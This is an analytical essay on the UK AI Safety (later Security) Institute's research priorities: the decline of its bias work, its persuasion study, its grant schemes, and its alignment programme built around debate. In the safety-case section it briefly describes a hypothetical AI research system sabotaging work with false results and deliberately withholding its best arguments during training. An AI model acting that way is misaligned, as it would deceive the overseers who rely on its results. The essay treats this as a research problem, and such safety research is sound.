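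All this weakens comparative advantage more as a justification for the institute's priorities than as an explanation of them. Officials in 2023 could sincerely have expected regulators to deal with bias and been wrong. Some evidence suggests, though, that nobody had carefully planned how to divide the work between the institute and regulators. After ministers removed bias from the institute's work in February 2025, Fortune asked the government who would monitor it instead and had received no reply by the time of publication (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). A press office can miss a deadline for many reasons, but an official with a settled plan could have answered by naming a regulator.

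### Pass rates and error rates

Some dangers are also easier to measure than others. For example, a laboratory can test a model's hacking ability with 50 puzzles, each with a hidden code that the model either finds or doesn't. If it finds 35, its pass rate is 70%. Another laboratory with the same model and puzzles should get roughly the same result, and a minister can compare it with last year's.

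In an invented example, an employer uses a hiring tool built on that model to screen 200 qualified applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The tool wrongly rejects 20 from the first group and 40 from the second, so the error rates are 10% and 20%. A second employer uses the same tool for a different job, with a lower cut-off score, and the error rate is 5% for both groups. The tool has no single discrimination score because the result depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's settings. A real employer would struggle to calculate such error rates because it seldom finds out which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

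COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, shows what such a study takes. Rost (2026) recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that journalists at ProPublica found the program was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants. They could find this only by looking at what happened to real people. Rost considers the program simple enough for anybody with statistical training to assess, if its owner disclosed the method. Research of this kind needs records and patience but not state secrets, which is one reason for a government to leave it to others.

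In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies how AI affects people and society, argued more generally that safety is not a property of a model that can be tested in isolation. A drug regulator knows fairly well how patients will take a medicine, but nobody can foresee all the products that companies will build on a general-purpose model. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found existing evaluation methods particularly poor at assessing effects on minority groups.

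However, it recommended that the AI Safety Institute work with regulators on tests of particular products in particular settings, which is nearly the opposite of specialising in what the institute can measure. It described this as the change "furthest from AISI's existing comfort zone".

The contrast between hacking and discrimination is also less sharp than the two examples suggest. A tester can give a chatbot the same CV a thousand times under two different names and count how often its recommendation changes, without any employer's cooperation. Such a test would miss much of the discrimination that arises in use, but a score on hacking puzzles also misses a lot, because the damage from a real attack depends on how well the target defends itself. The AI Security Institute says it develops frameworks for relating its test results to real-world risks, which it would not need to do if pass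 rates alone measured those risks.

DSIT knew about the measurement problem from the beginning. In the founding paper, it proposed that the institute might develop ways to measure the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society. The problem remained in May 2026, when Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) listed measuring societal impacts among the challenges for British public services. This could be because the problem is very hard or because few people have had the money to work on it.

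Measurability also fits the recruitment explanation, since researchers trained in automated testing would probably prefer dangers that produce a pass rate anyway.

### Alignment as a harder case

Judging by the methods in the 2025 agenda, the institute's fields differ greatly in how much they need a government.

| Field | Secret knowledge | Special access to models | Others able to do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
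| Chemical and biological misuse | Needed for the most sensitive questions | Needed to test before release | Companies, in part |
| Cyber misuse | Useful for choosing realistic attacks | Needed to test before release | Companies and security firms, in part |
| Autonomous systems | Little needed | Needed to test before release | Companies and non-profits |
| Control | Little needed | Knowledge of companies' internal systems helps | Companies and non-profits |
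| Alignment theory | None | Little needed | Companies and universities |

Alignment theory fits the original argument least well. The institute's researchers use mathematics such as game theory and complexity theory to look for conditions under which training would guarantee an honest system, then run experiments to check whether the theory holds for real models. A university department could do most of this without a security clearance. Irving co-wrote a 2018 paper on debate, one of the programme's central methods, long before he joined the government. The institute also divides alignment into smaller problems so that outsiders can work on them, which would make little sense if only a state could solve them.

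Nor does the institute claim in the 2025 agenda that a government has any special ability to find alignment methods.

A weaker version of the argument might still apply. Companies compete to release products and may neglect research that won't make money soon, or at all. DSIT allowed for this in 2023 by letting the institute do research that others neglected. A government also needs advice from people with no financial interest in the answer. Burnham drew on such advice when he quoted the institute's letter in November 2026. He also offered companies the institute's independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The need for independent advice is a good reason for a state to employ people who understand loss of control, but a weaker reason for them to invent alignment methods themselves.

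The weaker version of the argument also covers bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2024 that commercial incentives lead companies to prioritise testing for performance and reputational risks over problems that might matter more to society. If alignment qualifies for public research because companies neglect it, discrimination should qualify too. Somebody must have judged alignment more urgent or more promising, and comparative advantage cannot explain that judgement.

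### Discrimination that only a government could study

The founding paper creates another difficulty, because DSIT included bias in it and so did not think its own argument from comparative advantage ruled out work on bias. DSIT also extended the institute's scope beyond frontier models to specialised systems with a high potential for harm, which could have included some of the software that public bodies use to make decisions about people.

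The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release. Because the institute had voluntary access, it may have been the only public body in Britain that could test an unreleased general-purpose model for bias. If it had strictly applied its principle of doing the work only a government can do, it would have taken on this testing and left the study of individual employers to the EHRC.

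The state also has an advantage in studying its own use of AI. The human rights committee heard about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Outside researchers can struggle to get prison records, but a government laboratory could ask another department for them, and no company could refuse access to records the government held. The Ada Lovelace Institute had similarly proposed in 2024 that the AI Safety Institute study AI applications the government was already piloting and their effects on the people operating them.

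The institute came close to this in 2025. Its societal resilience team planned to focus on parts of life where people encounter AI systems they cannot necessarily control or consent to, a description that fits prisons and benefits offices well. But the team did not include discrimination in its list of risks.

There is a reasonable case for leaving investigations of bias in public services to another body. The institute reports to ministers, who might not welcome evidence that their own departments discriminate, and a legally independent regulator could publish such findings more safely. That would justify giving the institute a small role in these investigations, but not leaving bias out of its tests of companies' models, for which it already had the engineers and at least some of the access it needed.

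## What happened to work on bias and social harms

The institute's earliest research included tests of AI models for bias. If staff backgrounds determine priorities, hiring specialists in social harms should have produced more of this work. Between September 2023 and February 2024, the Taskforce and the institute announced that four people would work on social harms, but only Chris Summerfield clearly stayed.

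### The four specialists

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, would join it on secondment to develop social evaluations. In its October report, the Taskforce listed their organisation's work on "publicly sourced constitutions" among its partners' recent publications. A constitution here is a set of written principles for an AI model, so the work was more about who should set an AI system's rules than about whether the system discriminates. Hogarth did not describe any evaluation by Siddarth and Huang in that report or the next one, and he did not announce the end of their secondment. Secondments normally end without an announcement, so the lack of one isn't evidence of a dispute.

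Rumman Chowdhury had the expertise closest to what critics thought the institute lacked. The Taskforce introduced her on 30 October 2023 as "an expert in evaluating social harms from frontier models". Earlier that year she had led work on a large event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where members of the public tried to find faults in chatbots. Fourteen weeks after the announcement, Hogarth wrote that she and the institute had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating on our shared objectives", partly so that she could continue to focus on her other projects.

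Hogarth's word "partly" allows for other reasons, but he gave none, and Chowdhury does not appear to have published her own account. His explanation is plausible because she was still chief executive of Humane Intelligence when she joined the institute. She may also have disagreed with colleagues about priorities, but there is no public evidence that she did. Hogarth announced the departure of David Krueger, an alignment researcher, in the same paragraph, so the institute was losing early advisers from both research communities.

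Geoffrey Irving, another alignment specialist, joined as Krueger left, but Chowdhury's successor came from a different field. Summerfield, who took over the social work, studies how people think and decide, while Chowdhury had worked on the ethics of algorithms. The institute promised him a team of researchers, engineers and social scientists, so its social programme continued.

### The bias tests of 2023

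The Taskforce presented two studies of bias at the Bletchley summit, and the institute published summaries of them in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024).

One study examined representative bias, which is bias in how a model portrays groups of people. The researchers repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, using the same prompts on newer and more varied image models. They kept the first 12 pictures from each. The newer models produced better pictures, but the stereotypes remained. When the researchers asked for "a poor white person", some of the results still showed mostly people who were not white.

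The other study, which the institute designed itself, examined allocative bias, or bias in how a model distributes opportunities. The researchers invented teenagers with various hobbies, school interests and personalities, then changed only their sex or their parents' occupations. A chatbot playing each teenager's friend recommended a career. In the published example, the teenager liked French and history.

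| Parents | Recommended diplomat | Recommended historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

The researchers chose career advice because it could affect a real user's later earnings. But AISI did not name the model or give the number of trials, and it described the summit demonstrations as a way to show a broad audience the state of the field, rather than as robust research. The studies therefore do not show how common such bias is.

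They show that the institute had a workable test for it well before May 2024, when its published test results did not cover social effects.

Chowdhury probably had little time to contribute to the bias studies, because the Taskforce announced her only two days before the summit opened. The institute named the outside partners behind its summit work on hacking, safeguards and autonomous systems, but named none for the bias studies. Siddarth and Huang may have helped, or the Taskforce's machine-learning researchers may have done the studies alone. If the researchers worked alone, a team with few specialists in social harms produced a useful test of discrimination when the summit programme called for a demonstration of societal harm. This would count against a strict version of the recruitment explanation, in which researchers only study the risks they already care about.

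### How bias disappeared from the descriptions

Bias disappeared from the institute's description of its future work about a year before ministers publicly excluded it.

| Date | Document | Social effects named | Treatment of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sunak's speech announcing the institute | Bias and misinformation | Named as an example of social harm |
| November 2023 | Founding paper | Psychological effects, privacy, persuasion, bias, democracy and trust, discrimination | Named as a subject for early evaluations |
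| February 2024 | The institute's approach to evaluations | Effects on people who interact with AI; the tasks they use it for | Described as completed work, but missing from the definition of societal impacts |
| February 2025 | Press release on the new name | Fraud and child sexual abuse | Excluded |
| May 2025 | Research agenda | Societal resilience and human influence | Not mentioned among the risks |

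The February 2024 definition was broad enough to still cover a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to poorer teenagers. But the institute planned to study more realistic conversations next and to concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. It presented this as building on the bias studies, though the later work moved from how a model treats different people to how it affects anyone who talks to it.

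The institute said it had set its priorities after consulting industry and academia, looking for significant and plausible risks "where we have been able to establish in-house capability" or find a capable partner. This is unusually direct evidence for the recruitment explanation, because the institute said that the skills it could obtain affected what it studied. By that rule, an institute without a specialist in algorithmic bias would be less likely to work on the subject. However, managers decide which skills to hire, so the rule does not show whether the skills or the priorities came first.

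Ministers are a less likely cause of this change. Sunak was prime minister and Michelle Donelan was technology secretary both when the founding paper named bias and when the new definition left it out. They gave no public instruction to drop it. They could have given one privately, but Department for Science, Innovation and Technology documents from the period contain no sign of it.

### The political persuasion study

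The institute put considerable effort into social research under Summerfield. The largest published example is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. The study comprised three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, and Summerfield was one of its two senior authors.

Each participant rated how far they agreed with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to move them towards a particular position on one of 707 issues. They could stop after two exchanges or continue for up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statements again. The researchers compared their average opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

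GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive when it talked to people than when they read a 200-word argument it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. The researchers then tested what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A reward model, added to open-source models | 2.32 |
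| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The researchers had trained the reward model, a second AI system, on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a far larger version of GPT-4o. A group without access to the most powerful models could therefore still obtain a persuasive one.

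The researchers also used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. Models tended to persuade by making more claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Personalised arguments, which many people had feared most, made little difference. But the participants were paid and had agreed to take part, so the results may overstate how much a political chatbot could persuade someone who is free to leave the conversation.

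A study this size shows that the institute was willing to spend money and staff time studying effects that were neither secret nor limited to weapons. But Hackenburg and colleagues' three main questions were about the models' size, training and persuasion strategies, not whether models treat some groups worse than others.

This choice is hard to explain if the institute does only work that requires a government. Five of the ten authors worked at the institute and the others were at universities, including Oxford, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The research needed many volunteers and considerable money, but it needed no intelligence about threats, and the open-source models it tested required no special access. An equally large study of discrimination would have suited a public laboratory just as well.

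Summerfield's experimental training explains the choice better. Persuasion's connection to security may have helped too. The department already counted persuasion as a possible form of misuse, and Hackenburg and colleagues warned that hostile actors could use persuasive AI to create political unrest in rival countries. A manager who wanted social research that ministers and security officials would also value had a good reason to choose persuasion over bias.

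The persuasion research continued in June 2026, when *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* extended the comparison to experts in persuasion. The human influence team had also studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, according to the AI Security Institute's list of posts. No title or summary on that list mentions bias or discrimination, from its earliest entry in February 2024 to the end of October 2026.

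### The systemic safety grants

While its own staff concentrated on persuasion, the institute offered outside researchers money to study wider social risks. It first announced the programme at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* acknowledged that the institute had so far focused on how models themselves could be misused or cause accidental harm. It argued that risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model. For example, a reliable model could still do harm in a hospital whose staff had no way to notice its mistakes.

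The institute opened the programme to bids in October 2024 to understand the risks of using frontier AI in important sectors, build a research community and find promising remedies, according to AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*. Press coverage emphasised other dangers, such as the deepfakes, misinformation and cyber attacks mentioned in Quinn's *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*. But Meyer reported that the call also covered the possibility that AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce social biases. Bias therefore still had some place in the institute's plans under the Labour government, four months before Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, excluded it.

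Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment of more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel scored those, and AISI chose the final 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

No winning project has bias or discrimination in its title, and neither word appears in the institute's seven themes for the programme. Some projects covered related subjects. Researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University won funding for work on "ethically informed" safety in the public sector, and a team at Queen Mary University of London planned to study AI risks in the workplace. Either project could cover unfair treatment. Others dealt with disinformation during emergencies, AI in judicial decisions and the oversight of chatbots in medicine.

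Privacy received more support, with one project on wearable devices with built-in AI and another on AI systems that can work out where a photograph was taken. Jack Stilgoe, one of the critics in Politico's 2023 report on effective altruist influence, co-leads the photograph project. The institute was therefore willing to fund a prominent critic's work on a present-day harm outside its usual programme.

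The institute has published only the winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether it received strong bids on bias and turned them down. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported in 2024 that the institute would confirm the winners by the end of January 2025, but the institute did not announce them until 3 April. If it chose the winners on schedule, it did so before Kyle excluded bias, but if the selection was also late, the new remit may have affected it.

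The institute's next grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, had a clearer security purpose. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it also offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and it aimed to harden critical industries, prevent misuse and keep AI systems under human control. The criteria for social research still did not exclude bias. The AI Security Institute's societal resilience team said it looked for serious harms that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. A widely used chatbot that gave worse advice to poorer users might meet these criteria.

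### The change of name

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris. His department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department also announced a new criminal misuse team and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

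In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security". Both statements can be true only if the institute was doing little or nothing on bias by then. Hogarth's claim is wrong about the institute's original purpose. He had listed societal impacts among its four areas of testing a year earlier, and in his October 2023 report he had welcomed an expert in social harms. His claim is a much more accurate description of where most of the effort had gone.

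Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but cited no evidence of what the public expected. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely. This partly answered Fortune's earlier question about who would now monitor bias, which the department had not answered. The institute could test new models before release, but Kyle did not say that either programme would do so.

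Kyle (2025) described the change differently to Parliament on the same day. In *AI Security Institute*, he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that staff did not centre their work on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This makes the excluded work sound like a political judgement about language or values, but the institute's career study had measured how a chatbot's advice changed with a teenager's family background.

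Kyle still treated loss of control as a concern, warning in both documents that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. His letter contradicts Meyer, who had written on the day of the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". Bias was the only one of the institute's original concerns that Kyle explicitly gave to somebody else.

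### The critics of the new name

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had promised that the institute would tackle these harms, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

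Birtwistle was right that the institute's formal scope had narrowed. But he was objecting to the loss of a promise to work on bias and social harms, and the institute had published little such work in the previous year.

Others disliked the change for different reasons. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told The Independent that it was a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that large internet platforms would be left to decide which data should train AI models. By contrast, in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, its head of digital policy for the UK and EU, thought the institute was already too preoccupied with risk and should have become a centre for advice on using AI.

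Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, was now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. Her *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. She feared that superficial tests could give military uses of AI "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

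### Whether ministers ended the work on bias

The public record suggests that ministers mostly confirmed a decline that had already happened. The institute last published bias tests on 9 February 2024, a year before Kyle's announcement, and it had run those tests the previous autumn. Its leaders had already described the next stage of social research in terms other than bias. If Kyle had closed an active programme, there would probably be unfinished studies, a team that lost its work or at least some published results from 2024.

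Unpublished work is the main reason for doubt. The institute said in February 2024 that it would release only "a select portion" of its results, so its staff may have kept testing models for bias and sent the findings privately to companies. The October 2024 grant call also shows that some interest remained. Kyle's decision may have stopped projects that were too small or too early to appear in any public record.

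Kyle's motives may have had little to do with the institute's research. Meyer saw the announcement as part of a British effort to align with Donald Trump's administration, which opposed diversity programmes. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, although the British government said it refused because the declaration was unclear on global governance and contained too little on national security. If Kyle wanted to please Washington, dropping bias was an easy way to do it, because the institute had almost no visible work on bias to close.

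Ministers also had less effect on the rest of the institute's social research than the press release suggests. The department's account of the new focus did not mention studies of persuasion or emotional attachment, but the institute published its persuasion study five months later and kept recruiting social researchers. The social research that survived was the kind Summerfield's team already did, while the work that ended had lacked a specialist leader since Chowdhury left.

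## Who brought alignment research into the institute

Unlike the work on bias, alignment research gained a specialist leader in April 2024, when Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind. Ministers mostly described the institute's job in terms of crime and national security, and alignment is the part of its work furthest from that description. If staff ever chose a priority themselves, the evidence should therefore be easiest to find in the alignment work.

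### Irving's two accounts

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, welcomed Irving's appointment in February 2024. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, she said Britain could lead in AI safety only if it attracted "the world's top AI safety talent". In the remarks UKTN quoted, she did not mention what he would study.

When Irving started, most of the technical staff were testing what models could do and how well their safeguards worked. Irving recalled that he had asked what would be left for him if others already had evaluations covered, and that he had written his whiteboard list of topics because somebody replied, "What do you think?" The institute was evidently willing to let a senior recruit define much of his own job. He went on to spend most of his time on safety cases for loss of control.

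A safety case backs its argument with evidence. For example, a railway might argue that a new signalling system can't send two trains onto the same stretch of track, and support this with the design, the test results and the maintenance plan.

In *Reflections on AISI*, published in May 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving wrote that he and his colleagues started a safety case team soon after he arrived. They later split it into several teams because different risks needed different work. AI companies already had defences against the misuse of biology, for instance, so the institute's staff could try to break them, but experts still disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible at all. Irving called alignment "subtler still". At first he spent about 80% of his time as a technical adviser on safety cases. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's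 research teams, mainly on catastrophic risk.

Before joining the institute, Irving believed that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI company, and he saw the move as giving up that research to advise on policy. He now calls this "a bad take". He does not seem to have joined to build an alignment programme, but he returned to alignment once he had colleagues and some freedom. This suggests that recruits tend to return to what they know even when they don't arrive with a plan.

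Both accounts also invite readers to apply for jobs, so Irving had a reason to emphasise researchers' freedom. But he mentioned friction with the rest of government, which he thought had eased in many ways. In his experience, people who got results by doing things differently tended to receive more freedom afterwards. If that is right, officials were judging the research by its results and leaving much of the choice of projects to staff.

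### Debate as a way to make AI honest

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one agent claims that a program of 10,000 lines is secure. The judge can't check all of it, but if the other agent points to one line that leaks passwords, the judge only has to check that line. Since each agent earns a reward for exposing the other's false claims, training should favour honesty.

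Irving and his co-authors compared debate to a result in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge working alone with limited time can settle only problems in a class called NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that mathematicians believe is much larger. In a small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

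Because real AI systems are imperfect debaters, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes debates in which the agent arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even when its computing time is limited. The paper came out in November 2023, a month before Irving left DeepMind.

The method still had a serious weakness, because a dishonest agent could present an argument with a flaw that neither agent could find in a reasonable time. In 2025 the same three researchers published prover-estimator debate, a new version meant to make this a losing strategy. One agent breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another paper on the method, came out while Irving was still at the institute.

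Four of the institute's researchers, including Irving, combined his two interests. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. To argue that the system was safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
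2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while people are using it.
4. In this setting, a small number of errors cannot do unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet defend all four claims. For example, nobody knew how to ensure that a system had not deliberately avoided its best arguments during training. They wrote the sketch to find out which research was missing.

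*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticises this kind of work for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to present one after development, to justify releasing a model. This suggests that staff from aviation or nuclear power would have been much less likely to base a safety case on a mathematical theory of debate. They would probably still have written safety cases, since the Ministry of Defence had defined the term by 2007.

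### The Alignment Project

In March 2025, a month after its name changed, the institute announced that it would expand from testing models to researching solutions. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named three fields: safeguards against misuse, the control of untrusted AI systems, and alignment. It listed debate first among the existing alignment methods to improve.

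AISI's alignment team said in May that it would break proposed methods into safety case sketches, look for the gaps, and pay specialists in established fields to fill them. Many of these specialists would be new to alignment. The team used debate as its worked example and thought that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

AISI told job applicants that year that Irving led the team's research. Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, had worked at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism. This background allowed critics to cite him as a recruit from the AI safety community and ministers to cite him as a civil servant.

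Ministers launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing. Private investors were to back companies working on alignment. Other supporters included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA.

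OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026, along with several philanthropic and investment funds. UK ministers announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that £27 million was then available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. They did not say how much of it came from the British government.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

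Ministers had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change, but several of the people behind the first round had left by then, which may have contributed.

In June, Clark's *Import AI 461* (2026) reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team had left to found a non-profit called Sequent with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. Sequent soon became Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two of his colleagues from the institute, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. In July, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical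 safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the money depends on hiring and computing needs.

### How closely the research matches Irving's earlier work

The alignment team's own research closely matches what Irving had published before he joined, while the grants match it less well. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers systems that learn from rewards, invited researchers to test adversarial debate among other methods. But AISI's *Learning Theory* asked how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, which was not the main subject of either of Irving's debate papers. The institute chose the projects in the last three rows of the table to illustrate the range of its grants, so they probably make the grants look more varied than they are.

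| Research | Connection to debate | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment team's safety case sketch | Uses debate as the main method | Very close |
| Grant area on reinforcement learning | Includes tests of debate | Close |
| Grant area on learning theory | Could help to show whether debate training works | Loose |
| Scientist AI, from the non-profit LawZero | One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Partial |
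| Economics of rules and incentives for AI, led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Also studies how incentives shape behaviour | Loose |
| More predictable training, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | None | None |

AISI's *Our priority research areas* partly explains the pattern. It says that some topics have more detail than others largely because of the areas "we or our collaborators have focused on to date", and that the extra detail does not mean those topics matter more. Even so, the staff were directly acknowledging that their past work affected what they asked others to study, since applicants would have found the best-described problems easiest to bid for.

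The staff behind the Alignment Project also said they had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", and the winners included economists and physicists. This counts against the idea that they simply passed their community's existing agenda on to the government. But people have to know a community well to judge what it underrates, and a different staff might have asked what hospitals or employers underrate.

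The same few people appear at several points in this history. Irving had two co-authors in 2018: Paul Christiano, who later sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which supports the fund. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, was on the fund's advisory board. The institute did not mention that board when it described who had assessed the proposals, so his position is no evidence of favouritism. The board also included Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and Marcelo Mattar, a psychology professor.

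Irving and his colleagues took much of the agenda with them when they left. Resolution lists debate and learning theory among its research areas and hopes to prove that certain kinds of training would make unsafe behaviour very rare. The founders say they stayed outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell". They kept the same approach under a new employer, which is good evidence that it was theirs, but doesn't show that ministers had no interest in the subject.

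### What ministers had allowed

Ministers had allowed for alignment research before Irving arrived. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned tests for loss of control and said the institute would also "conduct and support" fundamental safety research in promising areas that others had neglected. That wording would cover both a research team and a grant programme.

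But the department did not use the word "alignment" in the paper. Its examples of such research included studying how models behave after training on data from other AI systems, and finding best practices for safe development. Officials could have done everything in the paper without hiring anybody to work on debate.

Later ministers supported alignment openly. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, launched the fund and said alignment had been part of the institute's work "since day one". His claim is doubtful, because alignment was not among the institute's listed priorities in 2023 or 2024, and Irving found it doing mostly testing when he arrived. By the time Kyle spoke, the institute had been advertising jobs on its alignment team for four months. Ministers therefore seem to have endorsed a programme that staff had already begun.

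Ministers and staff also gave different reasons for the work. Kyle mentioned national security but also growth, public services and skilled jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in February 2026 that alignment research would help build the trust people need before they adopt AI. In the same press release as Kyle, Irving warned of highly capable systems acting "beyond our ability to control". This suggests that researchers designed the programme and ministers found their own reasons to support it, although ministers tend to connect any announcement to the government's wider plans.

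The institute's alignment work also grew just after its public turn towards security. In the six months after Kyle announced the new name, the institute advertised alignment jobs, published an alignment agenda and opened the fund. In May 2025, UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported the growing emphasis on alignment. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the change of name as part of a British shift away from AI safety to match American priorities. That interpretation fits what happened to bias but not to alignment.

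Alignment survived partly because of Kyle's own choices. His statement to Parliament left bias to other programmes and could have excluded alignment too, but he said the country could not safely ignore danger from AI models themselves. Staff then described their work in terms that suited the new remit. The UK government's *The Alignment Project*, their official call for bids, asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security".

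The staff's decisions cannot always be separated from the ministers'. Irving recalled being asked in his first few days to check the technical details of the companies' Seoul commitments. Ministers later cited international agreements that the institute's staff had helped to write in support of its work.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that the institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes because the institute is an independent research organisation with many talented people. He thought safety researchers at AI companies had settled on too narrow a range of approaches. That is a reason to do independent research anywhere, and he and his colleagues soon left to do it at a non-profit. The idea that the institute does what only a government can do therefore explains little about why it took up alignment research.

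Ministers chose the broad subject of loss of control, but staff very probably chose to go beyond measuring that danger to research on preventing it, and almost certainly chose debate and the other methods. A different staff might have kept to testing, which was closer to the founding paper's examples. Some alignment work would probably have appeared anyway. AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from March 2026, describes a separate team that looks for misaligned behaviour in the most advanced models. That work extends the testing that ministers asked for in 2023, so the institute did not need a specialist in debate to propose it.

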